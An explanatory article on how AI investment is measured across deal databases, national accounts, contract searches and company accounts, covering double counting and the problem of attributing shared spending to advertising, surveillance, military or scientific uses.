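# Where AI investment goes and which capabilities it favours

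## What counts as AI investment, and how uses are told apart

AI investment is the money that companies, governments and other funders put into building or acquiring artificial intelligence systems, and into the equipment, data and skills those systems need. It includes a venture capitalist's stake in a start-up, a cloud company's new data centre, a university research grant and an army's order for drone software. A citizen might reasonably ask how much of this money pays for advertising, how much for surveillance, how much for weapons and how much for science.

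Accountants, statisticians and deal databases mostly record who paid and what kind of thing the money bought. They seldom record the purpose, and the buyer often has not decided on one.

### A popular answer and its source

According to a popular saying, AI is mostly for selling, spying, killing and gambling. People often credit it to Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades researching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human thought. The credit is correct, but his original claim was narrower. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) used "selling, killing, spying and gambling" as an informal summary of the practical focus of "the world's best funded AI teams and systems". He cited his 2020 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman for the phrase.

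Goertzel gave no figures. The line is part of an argument about ethics. He thinks the first AGIs are unlikely to develop mature ethical judgement if they grow out of systems that pursue military or corporate goals without question. He goes on to argue for decentralised development, and he has a stake in that conclusion because he works on SingularityNET, a network built on the same idea. That doesn't make him wrong, but the phrase was a critic's shorthand for what well-funded teams were working on around 2020, before chatbots reached a mass public.

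The saying is still worth testing, but the test depends on which of three claims it makes. It could mean that the best-funded teams work on selling and spying, which is a claim about people's projects; that most AI money pays for selling and spying, which is a claim about budgets; or that most AI use is selling and spying, which is a claim about what AI systems do. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false. The saying's list also includes "gambling", which presumably means financial trading, and leaves out science.

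### The kinds of money

In a venture deal, investors buy part of a private company, which spends their money on whatever it needs, such as salaries, rented computers or a sales team. Deal databases record this funding, along with other private financing, as private investment. They use the date of the deal, although the company may take years to spend the cash. Part of a large deal can also come as credit for computing time.

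Capital expenditure is a company's spending on long-lasting assets. In AI, that mainly means data centres, their chips and their power equipment. Listed companies report capital expenditure regularly, but usually for the whole firm or a large division, so readers cannot tell which machines are used for which product.

Research budgets pay for scientists, engineers and experiments in companies and public laboratories. The line between research spending and capital expenditure is unclear because companies can account for the same work differently. A company that rents processors to train a model records the rent as a running cost, but if it buys them, it records a capital asset and spreads the cost over several years.

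Governments pay for AI mainly through grants and procurement. A grant gives money for a stated purpose, usually research, and the government receives no product in return. In procurement, an agency buys software, cameras or a service. Unless the purchase is secret, procurement records tend to show more about use than other records do, because the buyer has to describe what it wants.

Some definitions are much broader. In September 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission released a shared framework for measuring AI investment. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* explains that the framework treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, has many uses and improves as it spreads. A factory gained little from electric current until it had bought motors and trained people to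 run them. By the same reasoning, the OECD counts corporate training and the pay of computing specialists and university teachers as AI investment, along with research, hardware, software, databases and an AI-related share of spending on brands and design.

The framework sorts AI investment into ten items, none of which is a use. It counts an engineer who tunes advertising auctions and one who writes software for a telescope under the same item, the pay of computing specialists. For the European Union in 2023, the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* estimates that skills made up 41 per cent of AI spending, data and equipment 37 per cent, research and development 13 per cent and other intellectual property 9 per cent, and that private payers covered 73 per cent of the total. These estimates show what the money bought and who paid, but not what the AI was used for.

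### From announcement to payment

The OECD also warns that published figures mix actual spending with soft commitments, budget allocations and multi-year political plans.

Suppose an army signs a ten-year contract for AI software that tracks vehicles and supplies, and the press release values it at $10 billion. In many large contracts, that figure is a contract ceiling, the most the army could ever order. The army may have committed to buying only a few million dollars' worth. Each year the defence ministry asks for money in its budget request, and the legislature appropriates a sum, which gives the ministry legal permission to commit it. When an official signs an order for a batch of software, the government takes on an obligation, a legal duty to pay. The government spends the money only when it pays the company's invoice after delivery.

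The invented contract might run like this:

| Stage | What has happened | First year | All ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | The army and the company have signed an agreement with a maximum value | – | $10 billion (contract ceiling) |
| Budgeted | The ministry has asked for money | $900 million | $7.5 billion |
| Appropriated | The legislature has allowed the ministry to commit money | $700 million | $6 billion |
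| Obligated | The army has placed binding orders | $550 million | $4.2 billion |
| Spent | The company has received payment | $300 million | $4 billion |

A journalist could correctly report the contract at its $10 billion ceiling in the first week, and an auditor could correctly report $4 billion at the end of the decade. The figures differ because the army ordered less than the ceiling allowed and a few orders fell through before delivery. Spending can also exceed the original ceiling if the army likes the software and negotiates a higher one. Adding up several rows for the same contract counts the same money more than once.

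Even the $4 billion would include money for laptops, training courses and the contractor's help desk rather than AI. Whoever compiles the national total has to decide whether to count the whole payment or estimate the part spent on AI.

Private money passes through similar stages, but no legislature votes on it and it leaves fewer public traces. A company announces a plan to put a large sum into data centres over several years. Its board approves a yearly budget, its managers sign orders with chip makers and builders, and the payments later appear in the accounts as capital expenditure. Outsiders see the announcement, the company-wide total for capital expenditure, and whatever the firm discloses about its outstanding commitments. A cancelled plan may leave no public record beyond the original press release.

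### Three layers where money enters

Whatever its kind and stage, a sum can enter AI at three depths.

Chips and data centres form the bottom layer and supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. General models, which researchers also call foundation models, form the middle layer. Developers train them on broad data so that customers can use them for many tasks. Applications form the top layer and are finished products that do a particular job, such as a licence-plate reader, a system that picks which advertisement a phone displays, or a program that predicts how a protein folds.

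An order for processors records the buyer, price and delivery date, but not what the processors will be used for. The same processors can rank advertisements and run climate simulations. Money spent on a general model is just as hard to assign to a use, because the developer pays for training once and later customers may include a marketing agency, a hospital and a defence ministry. The paperwork usually names a use only when somebody builds or buys an application.

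An investment's use is usually clear at the application layer and unclear at the bottom layer, but there are exceptions to both. A secure data centre on a military base is at the bottom layer, but its location shows what it is for. An office assistant that summarises documents is an application, but the purchase order does not show whether the documents are sales reports or intelligence files.

Ben Goertzel's software shows on a small scale why it is hard to divide AI investment by use. In the *Ben Goertzel* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes OpenCog, an open-source framework that he and others launched in 2008 as a base for many kinds of AI program. His team used it in a project for Cisco, the network equipment company, to combine what separate neural networks had detected in camera footage of street scenes. At the time of the interview, the team was also analysing data for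 COVID clinical trials and working with Hanson Robotics, which makes humanlike robots. A thousand-dollar donation to OpenCog would have supported work close to surveillance, work close to medicine, and robotics, and nobody could have said how much went to each.

Attribution is the problem of deciding which use a sum of money belongs to when it pays for something that serves several. Electricity companies face a mild version of this problem. A power station serves all their customers, but each customer has a meter, so the company can divide the cost by consumption. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a log of computing time sorted by task. Cloud companies and model developers privately hold much of the data needed for such a log, but even they may not know what customers do with the output.

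### Four uses and where they overlap

Advertising AI selects, prices, places, writes or measures paid messages. Recommendation systems that fill social media feeds are harder to classify. They hold users' attention, which the company sells to advertisers, but they aren't directly involved in the sale, so an analyst could reasonably include or exclude them.

Surveillance AI collects or analyses information about people in order to identify, follow or profile them. Its buyers include police forces and intelligence agencies, but also employers, landlords and shops. Advertisers also track and profile people. The working distinction between surveillance and advertising is purpose, because a police force profiles people to watch or control them and an advertiser does it to sell something.

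Military AI is any AI that armed forces and defence ministries acquire for their work. It includes weapons, but a program that predicts when a truck will need new brakes is also military AI if an army buys it for its trucks. Total investment in military AI therefore overstates investment in AI for killing.

AI for civilian science helps people find things out, such as the shape of a protein, next week's weather or a new battery material. Universities and commercial drug companies both do this work. The word "civilian" excludes weapons research, although defence ministries also fund basic science that is not aimed at developing weapons.

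Many uses of AI fall outside these four, including programming tools, customer service, office software, entertainment, finance and routine medical care, so the shares of the four should not add up to 100 per cent.

Uses also overlap. A company might spend $30 million developing cameras that recognise a vehicle and follow it from street to street. A city police force buys a set for $4 million, and an army buys the same set at the same price to guard a base. The product is dual-use, meaning that it has both military applications and civilian or policing ones. The police purchase is surveillance. The army's purchase is surveillance by function and military by buyer, and a table that enters it in both columns inflates the total by $4 million. The $30 million of development is even harder to classify. An analyst could split it evenly because the two sales were equal, or assign it all to surveillance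 because the cameras were designed with the police in mind. Neither rule is wrong, but the surveillance share of the development money is 50 per cent under the first and 100 per cent under the second.

Accurate spending figures can also understate the capability a buyer gains, as with location data. A weather app records where a phone goes so that advertisers can reach people near their shops. The app's owner sells the records to a data broker, a firm that trades in personal information, and a government agency buys a subscription from the broker to trace people's movements. Advertising money paid for the collection, the storage and most of the analysis. A count of surveillance spending would include only the agency's subscription fee, although building the tracking system itself might have cost the agency many times as much.

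### Who pays, who uses it and what it was built to do

Many arguments about where AI money goes involve three separate questions: who pays for the system, who uses it, and what its makers built it to do. With the location data, advertisers paid, a government agency became a user, and the designers meant to sell things to people near shops.

Goertzel told Fridman about working with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies. The researchers were looking at how to simulate seven regions of the brain working together, using realistic models of neurons, to reproduce the thinking of an analyst searching a map for terrorists. This project counts as intelligence spending if sorted by who paid for it, but as computational neuroscience if sorted by the work itself. Scientists would handle the simulation day to day, though the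 problem it modelled came from intelligence work. The Cisco project is almost the reverse, because the client was a commercial company but the function, interpreting street camera footage, is one that a police force or traffic department could want.

Which question matters depends on what the citizen is worried about. Someone who fears that funders steer research should look first at who pays, since payers choose which projects go ahead. Someone who fears being watched has more reason to ask who uses the system, which can change long after the money is spent, when a broker finds a new customer or an agency signs a new licence. The purpose a system was built for is the best guide to which abilities its makers tried to improve. Goertzel's phrase was originally about purpose, so people who repeat it as a claim about where the money goes need different evidence.

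## How AI investment is counted and why the totals disagree

Two OECD figures for AI investment in 2023 differ widely because they measure different things. The first, $123.6 billion worldwide, is what venture capitalists paid for stakes in young AI companies. The second, €257 billion for the European Union alone, is an estimate of what companies and governments spent on AI engineers, software, machines, research and much else.

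Researchers measure AI investment in four main ways. They add up investment deals, estimate AI's part of the national accounts, search public contracts for AI terms, or make estimates from company accounts and computing costs. The results can differ more than tenfold, and much of the difference comes from decisions about what counts as AI.

### Deal databases

Calculating a yearly total for AI investment requires a list of AI companies and a record of what they raised. Quid, a data-analysis firm, holds more than 8 million company profiles from the commercial databases Capital IQ and Crunchbase. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that Quid's analysts search company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning". For private investment,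 they include only firms that have raised more than $1.5 million. The figures for 2025 still use keyword searches and the same threshold, according to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026).

The OECD buys its data from Preqin, a British firm that tracks private capital. Its methodological note, *Preqin data*, gives a longer list of search terms. Analysts start from Preqin's industry tags and then look for general terms such as "machine learning", techniques such as "neural network" and applications such as "computer vision" and "autonomous vehicles". They leave out mergers and sales of existing shares, because that money goes to other investors rather than to the start-up.

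Both systems label whole companies. Suppose a firm that sells stock-control software to shops raises $50 million and spends $5 million of it on machine-learning forecasting. The database records all $50 million as AI investment if the firm's website mentions AI, and none of it otherwise. Young companies have a reason to mention AI when investors are looking for it.

The two databases give these totals, in billions of dollars that investors agreed to pay:

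| | Quid, private investment | Preqin, venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | 145.4 | 257.3 |
| World, 2023 | 104.3 | 123.6 |
| World, 2025 | 344.7 | 258.7 |
| United States, 2025 | 285.9 | 194 |
| China, 2025 | 12.4 | 13.9 |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
| Generative AI, 2025 | 170.9 | 35.3 |

The Quid figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the Preqin figures from the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which puts AI's share of all venture capital in 2025 at 61 per cent. Part of the gap for 2025 arises because Quid counts private investment, which includes private equity and private debt as well as venture capital. This broader scope should make Quid's total larger, but in 2021 Preqin's was larger by $112 billion. AI funding in 2025 had just climbed back to its earlier peak according to Preqin's figures,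 but had more than doubled according to Quid's.

The OECD's broader search terms probably explain some of the reversal. Companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles drew $147.4 billion between 2012 and 2022, more than any other industry in the OECD's AI data. A maker of self-driving cars might not describe itself as an AI company. Preqin also adds deals to past years as it learns of them, so the total for 2025 may still rise.

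The British figures show how much investment totals can depend on a few deals. The OECD reports that three large deals with British AI firms came to $6.7 billion in 2025, which is more than Quid records for the entire country. Quid must have left out at least one of these deals, counted it under another country or deal type, or recorded a smaller amount for it.

Preqin's 2025 total for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, is even odder because it is smaller than the $40 billion that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised in a single round that year. The OECD's list of generative AI keywords is longer than the one Quid used, so a narrow search isn't the obvious explanation. The cause may be how Preqin describes the largest laboratories, or how it records the size and date of their funding.

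*Preqin data* also warns that the subsets of AI deals overlap and do not add up to the total. Adding them can count a company twice, such as one that designs chips for image generators and falls under both generative AI and compute. It can also leave out a company that falls under neither, such as one that reads medical scans.

Even a complete database of private deals would leave out much AI investment. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held generative AI companies* (2025) identifies the main omissions: listed companies, firms' own spending on research, wages and infrastructure, and public money. Public money is a large source of AI investment in China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds there, which invest for profit and for state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

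Stanford HAI also publishes a much larger figure for 2025, $581.7 billion of "corporate investment", which includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the cash goes to the previous owners, who may spend it on anything, so the larger total is a poor measure of money put into building AI.

### National accounts

National accounts, the official statistics from which governments calculate gross domestic product, record what a country spends on software, machines and research. The standard behind the current figures has no entry for AI. In their 2020 paper *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, European Commission researchers Daniel Nepelski and Maciej Sobolewski therefore estimated AI investment indirectly. They multiplied spending that official statistics do record by an AI intensity coefficient, an estimate of AI's share of that spending.

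Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, applied a new version of this method for the OECD and the Commission. In symbols:

AI investment = (S₁ × c₁) + (S₂ × c₂) + … + (S₁₀ × c₁₀)

Each S is a country's total spending on one of ten items, such as software or staff training, and each c is the coefficient for that item. Three of the German items for 2023 illustrate the arithmetic. The researchers publish the coefficients and the results, so dividing each result by its coefficient gives the approximate total spending. ICT stands for information and communication technology.

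| Item | Total spending | Coefficient | What the coefficient measures | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and databases | €29.6 billion | 0.205 | AI patents relative to ICT patents | €6.1 billion |
| Research and development | €123 billion | 0.088 | Average of AI's share of patents (0.025) and of scientific publications (0.151) | €10.8 billion |
| Pay of ICT specialists | €128 billion | 0.243 | AI specialists as a share of ICT specialists | €31.1 billion |

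The other seven items bring Germany's total to €59.2 billion. For the whole EU, the method gives estimated spending of €257 billion in 2023. The shares given earlier come to €105 billion for skills, €95 billion for data and equipment, €33 billion for research and development and €23 billion for the rest.

Fonteneau and colleagues give a range of €220 to €294 billion, which they calculated by raising and lowering the coefficients according to how much these vary between countries. The range therefore does not measure how far the coefficients may be from their true values. When the researchers used a different set of coefficients that relied less on patents, the EU total fell by only 6 per cent, but France's figure fell from €44.1 billion to €36.7 billion and Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion.

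Estimating AI spending from patents requires two large assumptions. If 15 per cent of software patents involve AI, the method treats AI as 15 per cent of the value of software on the market, and then as 15 per cent of what customers spend on software. A patent share is decent evidence of how inventors divide their effort among technologies, and it allows rough comparisons between countries with similar patenting habits. But it doesn't measure spending, because a patent may protect a product worth billions or one that nobody ever made. Some firms also keep their methods secret or release them as open-source software, and a country that imports its AI may spend heavily while holding few patents. The latest patents in the study date from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released.

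The weakness is visible in the estimates for small countries. Lithuania's coefficient for software is 1.333, which is possible because the researchers defined AI patents and ICT patents separately, so AI patents need not be a subset of ICT patents. As a result, Lithuania appears to have invested €1.7 billion in AI software, more than the roughly €1.3 billion it spent on all software. Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so its estimated investment in AI software is zero. Its total is €69 million, compared with €1.2 billion for neighbouring Croatia.

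The largest single item, the pay of ICT specialists, makes up about €101 billion of the EU's €257 billion. It is estimated without patents, but just as indirectly. Nobody had counted AI specialists country by country, so the researchers used the number of university places on courses with AI content. By this measure, 57 per cent of Romania's ICT specialists are AI specialists, which is hard to believe.

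The coefficients are no better than the ten items at showing what AI is used for, because a patent on pattern recognition could apply to street cameras or cancer scans. The method separates public from private money, but it groups public administration, defence, education and health care into a single public sector, so an air force's targeting software is counted together with a hospital's booking system.

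An earlier estimate by the same approach came out at a small fraction of the size. Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the EU's AI investment in 2020 at €12.7 to €16 billion. The OECD figure for 2023 is 16 to 20 times as large. Both studies count the same ten items, so a broad idea of "investment" cannot explain the gap. The coefficients explain far more. For research spending the Joint Research Centre used AI's share of each country's own patents, 1.36 per cent on average, but for its other patent-based items it applied the same worldwide share to every country. Those worldwide shares are its first two figures below. All the other figures are averages across countries:

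| AI as a share of | Joint Research Centre | OECD and Commission |
|---|---|---|
| ICT patents | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| All patents | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| ICT specialists | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| University programmes | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The Joint Research Centre searched the text of patents for terms from an AI dictionary. Fonteneau and colleagues counted every patent in certain core AI classes, plus patents in related classes that contained AI keywords. The last row shows the opposite pattern, but it applies only to university teachers' pay, a tiny item in the newer estimate.

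For data and equipment, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap is real growth and how much comes from the change of method. The Joint Research Centre's upper estimate for 2020 was €4.6 billion, and the OECD's figure for 2023 is about 21 times that. The growth rates that Fonteneau and colleagues report imply that their method gives about €40 billion for 2019. Growth after 2019 therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.4, and the change of method for a factor of about 9. Part of the factor of 9 comes from timing, because the Joint Research Centre averaged patents from 2010 to 2018, when AI was rarer. But the newer method gives about €20 billion even for 2015, more than four times the Centre's upper estimate for 2020.

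Both published ranges stay within 15 per cent of their midpoints, but they leave out the most important uncertainty, which is how to count AI patents. A reasonable change in the counting method changes the estimate several-fold.

### Searching public contracts

Analysts can estimate government spending on AI by searching contract and grant records for "artificial intelligence" and adding up the matches. Fonteneau and colleagues mention that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has studied US federal spending project by project in this way. They also cite Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, which estimated that the EU allocated €10 billion to AI projects between 2014 and 2020.

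The great merit of this method is that every sum comes with a description, so an analyst can sort the money by use. Its weakness is that officials write the descriptions for their own purposes. Suppose a city signs four contracts in a year:

| Contract | Value | Mentions AI? | Actually buys AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras that read number plates | $40 million | No | $40 million |
| Flood forecasts | $5 million | Yes | $5 million |
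| Advice on an AI policy | $2 million | Yes | None |
| General computer support, with a chatbot | $100 million | Yes | $3 million |

A keyword search of the city's contracts identifies $107 million as AI. The city actually bought $48 million of AI, and the search found only $8 million of that. The error is worse when spending is broken down by use. Surveillance accounted for $40 million of the $48 million, or 83 per cent, but the search found no spending on it.

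Searches of contract records for AI tend to miss some purchases and wrongly include others. An official who buys face matching, predictive maintenance or a self-steering drone may name the task but not the technique, and secret contracts do not appear in the records. A search can also return contracts for conferences about AI, contracts with standard clauses that forbid suppliers to use it, and agriculture ministry contracts in which "AI" means artificial insemination.

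Adding search terms catches more of the missing systems but also returns more false matches, so someone has to read the results. The count also rises without any new purchase if officials begin to write "AI-enabled" where they used to write "automated". Contract records may list both an obligation and a ceiling, so two analysts using identical search terms can publish very different totals from the same contracts.

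### Company accounts and compute estimates

Audited capital expenditure figures are among the most reliable data on AI investment because they record assets a company has acquired, but they seldom separate AI from other spending. Amazon's accounts cover warehouses as well as data centres, and a data centre may run an airline's booking system as well as an AI model. An analyst usually has to assume what share goes to AI. For a company with $100 billion of capital expenditure, raising the assumed share from 60 to 80 per cent adds $20 billion to the estimate of its AI investment without any new evidence.

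Analysts can also estimate spending from the amount of computing used. A laboratory that rents 10,000 processors around the clock at $2 an hour each pays about $175 million a year (10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2). At $3 an hour, it pays $263 million. Large customers negotiate their prices in private, and outsiders often have to infer the number of processors from chip sales, power supplies or remarks to the press, so errors in the price and the processor count multiply.

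Better information is available for a few laboratories. Stanford HAI, using data from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, roughly half on research and half on running models for users. This split shows more about what the money was for than the capital accounts do, but it doesn't separate one kind of use from another, such as advertising copywriting from biology.

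Most of this spending is rent paid to cloud companies for machines that those companies already count in their own capital expenditure. Adding the two figures together therefore counts some of the machines twice.

### Counting the same money twice

Double counting is easiest to see in a simple example. An investor puts $10 billion into an AI laboratory. The laboratory spends $2 billion on staff and pays $8 billion to a cloud company for computing. Of that $8 billion, the cloud company spends $6 billion on chips and $2 billion on electricity, staff and other costs.

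| Payment | Amount | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to laboratory | $10 billion | Deal database |
| Laboratory to cloud company | $8 billion | Compute estimate |
| Cloud company to chip maker | $6 billion | Capital expenditure |
| Sum of the three | $24 billion | |

Each entry is correct, but only $10 billion entered the chain. It paid for $6 billion of chips, $2 billion of cloud running costs and $2 billion of laboratory staff. To avoid double counting, an analyst has to count at a single point in the chain, such as what investors put in or what the final resources cost.

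The cloud company usually buys the chips before it receives the rent, perhaps with borrowed money. In a given year, lenders may therefore have put in $6 billion on top of the investor's $10 billion, and the cloud company repays them later from the laboratory's rent. An annual total can correctly include both amounts, but a total over the life of the chips has to subtract the repayment.

Announcements add to the problem because they mix money at different stages. According to Stanford HAI's timeline, in 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion from investors, signed a five-year, $300 billion computing contract with Oracle, and launched Stargate, a joint venture that plans to invest $100 billion to $500 billion in data centres. These sums can add up to $840 billion, but the first is funding, the second is a promise of payments that begin in 2027, and the third is a plan. They also overlap, because the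 capacity in the Oracle contract is for Stargate and OpenAI can use its investors' money to pay Oracle.

In some deals, a supplier finances its own customer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced such a deal with Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia in November 2025. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, which would run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. If both invest the maximum, up to half of Anthropic's bill could come from the two companies that benefit from the purchase. A deal database would show $15 billion of private investment, a compute estimate would eventually show $30 billion of spending, and the chips would appear in Microsoft's accounts.

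Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and data centres financed this way are still real. Nvidia and Microsoft also take a real risk, because their stakes will lose value if Anthropic fails. But the arrangement makes demand harder to count, because an investment round and a large order normally look like two independent signs of it, and here they are parts of the same deal. The investment figures are also maximums, not money already paid.

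The national accounts method also has a double-counting problem. Statisticians usually value software that a company writes for itself by adding up what it cost to make, which is mostly programmers' pay. Fonteneau and colleagues count both software and the full pay of AI specialists as investment, so an engineer's salary can enter the €257 billion total once as pay and again as part of the program the engineer wrote. They justify this broad treatment by arguing that AI is immature, so training people and employing them both build for the future. That is a reasonable view of investment, but it makes the total larger than the amount spent, and the published figures do not show by how much.

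Comparisons between totals produced by different methods need care. The OECD's venture capital brief says that AI investment in the EU in 2023 was up to €294 billion, about 2.4 times that year's venture capital for AI. This compares the top of a European range with a worldwide total, and the ratio is 2.4 only if one euro equals one dollar. The two totals also overlap wherever a European start-up spent its investors' money on engineers or software.

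### What the 2025 national accounts standard will change

In March 2025 the United Nations Statistical Commission adopted a new System of National Accounts, the standard that statistical offices follow. It names AI as an asset for the first time. The 2008 version put computer software and databases in one class. The OECD's *Investment* shows that the new version gives software, "including artificial intelligence systems", its own class and puts data and databases together in another. According to Fonteneau and colleagues, the guidance behind the change calls for AI to be listed as an "of which" item, a separate line showing how much of the software total is AI.

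The guidance also settles some questions of double counting. The cost of producing a training dataset counts towards data, not the AI system. A company's ongoing payments for a data service that its AI needs count as running costs, not investment. Statisticians will value AI systems that companies build for themselves at their production cost. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to give conservative estimates, because a successful model may be worth far more than its developer spent on it.

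The new AI line will cover much less than the totals in use today. Chips will still be counted as computer hardware and data centre buildings as structures, with no separate entry for AI in either category, so a country could spend heavily on data centres and record little of it as AI investment. The pay of AI specialists will count only where it goes into making an asset.

Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030 at the latest, with early versions from the most advanced statistical offices before then. The OECD does not expect data covering enough countries for comparison until around 2030. Even then, the accounts will classify AI systems by asset type, so a program that places advertisements and one that predicts protein shapes will go on the same line.

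## Private capital by field, and the part that serves every use

Deal databases show more about what AI investment is used for than the national accounts do, because they describe each company as well as listing the sum it raised. Stanford HAI uses Quid's data to divide the $344.7 billion of private investment in 2025 among 25 fields. The largest field by far is a catch-all for technology that all the others can use.

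### Private investment by field

The table lists the two largest fields and those closest to advertising, military use and science. The sums are what investors agreed to pay in 2025.

| Field | Private investment, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 41.6% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9.2% |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3.4% |
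| Pharmaceutical | $10.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Defence | $5.3 billion | 1.5% |
| Biotech | $4.8 billion | 1.4% |
| Marketing and digital advertising | $2.5 billion | 0.7% |
| Drones | $1.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Seventeen other fields | $97.8 billion | 28.4% |
| In no listed field | $35.7 billion | 10.3% |

The last row is the difference between the 25 fields, which add up to about $309 billion, and the published total. Stanford HAI does not explain it.

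The breakdown has no separate field for surveillance. A start-up whose cameras recognise faces might appear under the Internet of Things (networked devices, $14.6 billion), cybersecurity ($8.4 billion), data management or the catch-all, so the breakdown doesn't show how much investors put into surveillance companies in 2025. Investment in "gambling", the fourth item in Goertzel's phrase, is nearly as hard to identify. The closest field is financial technology ($6.5 billion), which probably includes payment apps as well as trading systems.

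Start-ups in medicine, drugs and biotech raised $27.2 billion, almost three times as much as those in advertising, defence and drones together. This appears to contradict the saying, but the big advertising platforms develop their AI in-house and armies buy theirs with public money, so a deal database omits most of that spending.

The catch-all field could include companies that build data centres, train chatbots or sell tools for overseeing AI systems. Stanford HAI warns that the field mixes several priorities, and treats its growth as a sign that money is moving into the foundations of AI rather than as a measure of any one activity.

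A few very large deals also dominate the figures. Only 28 of the 5,505 deals in 2025 exceeded $1 billion, but one of them, OpenAI's $40 billion round, was worth 12 per cent of the year's total. Quid probably files OpenAI under models. If so, moving the company to the field for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) would cut models' share from 42 to 30 per cent and raise agents' share from 2 to 14 per cent.

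The OECD's venture capital figures, which come from the rival database Preqin, include a similarly broad category, "IT infrastructure and hosting". AI firms in this category raised $109.3 billion in 2025, up from $47.4 billion the year before. They include Databricks, whose software stores and analyses company data, and model developers such as Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. AI firms in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology raised $20 billion, less than the $25 billion they raised in 2021, during the pandemic.

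The two databases give different totals for private investment but similar shares by field. In both, infrastructure took 42 per cent, and health and drugs took just under 8 per cent. Some of that agreement must be coincidence, because the categories differ. Quid might well put a company like Databricks under data management, and adding that field to its catch-all infrastructure category raises the general-purpose share to 51 per cent. On either count, at least two-fifths of the private money went to companies whose products can serve almost any use.

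### How far the shared money could move the totals

One way to handle the shared money is to calculate the lowest and highest possible share for each use. The low figure includes only the fields named for that use. The high figure adds the whole catch-all category, as if every data centre and model developer in it served only that use.

For military AI, the named fields are defence and drones, which raised $6.7 billion, or about 2 per cent of the $344.7 billion. Adding the catch-all's $143.2 billion gives $149.9 billion, or 43.5 per cent. The same calculation for the other uses gives these ranges:

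| Use | Fields named for it | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Marketing and digital advertising | 0.7% | 42.3% |
| Surveillance | None | 0% | 41.6% |
| Military | Defence, drones | 1.9% | 43.5% |
| Civilian science | Pharmaceutical, biotech | 4.5% | 46.0% |

Every range is equally wide because the calculation adds the same $143.2 billion each time. The four highest shares add up to 173 per cent, so they can't all be true. None of them is plausible even on its own, because people also use general models for programming, office work and homework. The lowest shares are too low because they leave out general models, which armies, advertisers and laboratories also use.

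The low figures are not strict minimums either. Some drone makers sell to farmers and film crews, and leaving out drones lowers the military figure to 1.5 per cent. The low figure for science, by contrast, may leave out too much. Adding the medical field would raise it to 7.9 per cent, but a good part of that field is probably routine care, such as software that books appointments or writes up doctors' notes.

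The high figures would rise if they included data management, cloud computing and semiconductors, which also serve many uses and raised another $46.3 billion. Adding those three fields and the $35.7 billion that falls in no listed field would raise the military maximum to 67 per cent.

Any ranking of the four uses by private investment depends on how the analyst divides the shared catch-all category, and a small change in that division matters more than anything in the named fields. If only one-twentieth of the category served armies, that would be $7.2 billion, more than all the defence and drone start-ups raised.

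### Four rules for dividing shared spending

An analyst could divide shared spending by the company's stated purpose, by what its customers pay, by the computing each use takes up, or by what its funders want.

Suppose a company raises $1 billion and spends all of it on training one general model, which it promises in a press release will speed up scientific discovery. A pension fund puts in $500 million because it wants a good return, and has no view on the product. A defence ministry's investment fund puts in $300 million, hoping to get military software, and an advertising group puts in $200 million because it wants to automate its copywriting.

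Once the model is on sale, advertising agencies provide 40 per cent of the revenue, a defence ministry 20 per cent, laboratories and police forces 10 per cent each, and other businesses the remaining 20 per cent. Their shares of computing time are different. The laboratories use 35 per cent because they get a discount and run long simulations. The police use 20 per cent because they analyse video around the clock. The agencies use 15 per cent, mostly to generate short texts. The ministry pays a high price for a secure service but rarely switches it on, so it uses 5 per cent. Other businesses use the remaining 25 per cent.

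The four rules split the $1 billion as follows, in millions of dollars:

| Rule | Advertising | Surveillance | Military | Science | Other or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Customers' revenue | 400 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Compute used | 150 | 200 | 50 | 350 | 250 |
| Funder's intent | 200 | 0 | 300 | 0 | 500 |

The first rule assigns all of the money to science, and the last assigns none. The amount assigned to military use ranges from zero to $300 million. These differences come from the choice of rule, since the facts about the company are the same in every row.

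Stated purpose is the easiest rule to apply because it requires only a website or a press release, and field labels in deal databases usually restate it. It is also the easiest to game, since a company that wants public goodwill has an incentive to mention cancer research before advertising.

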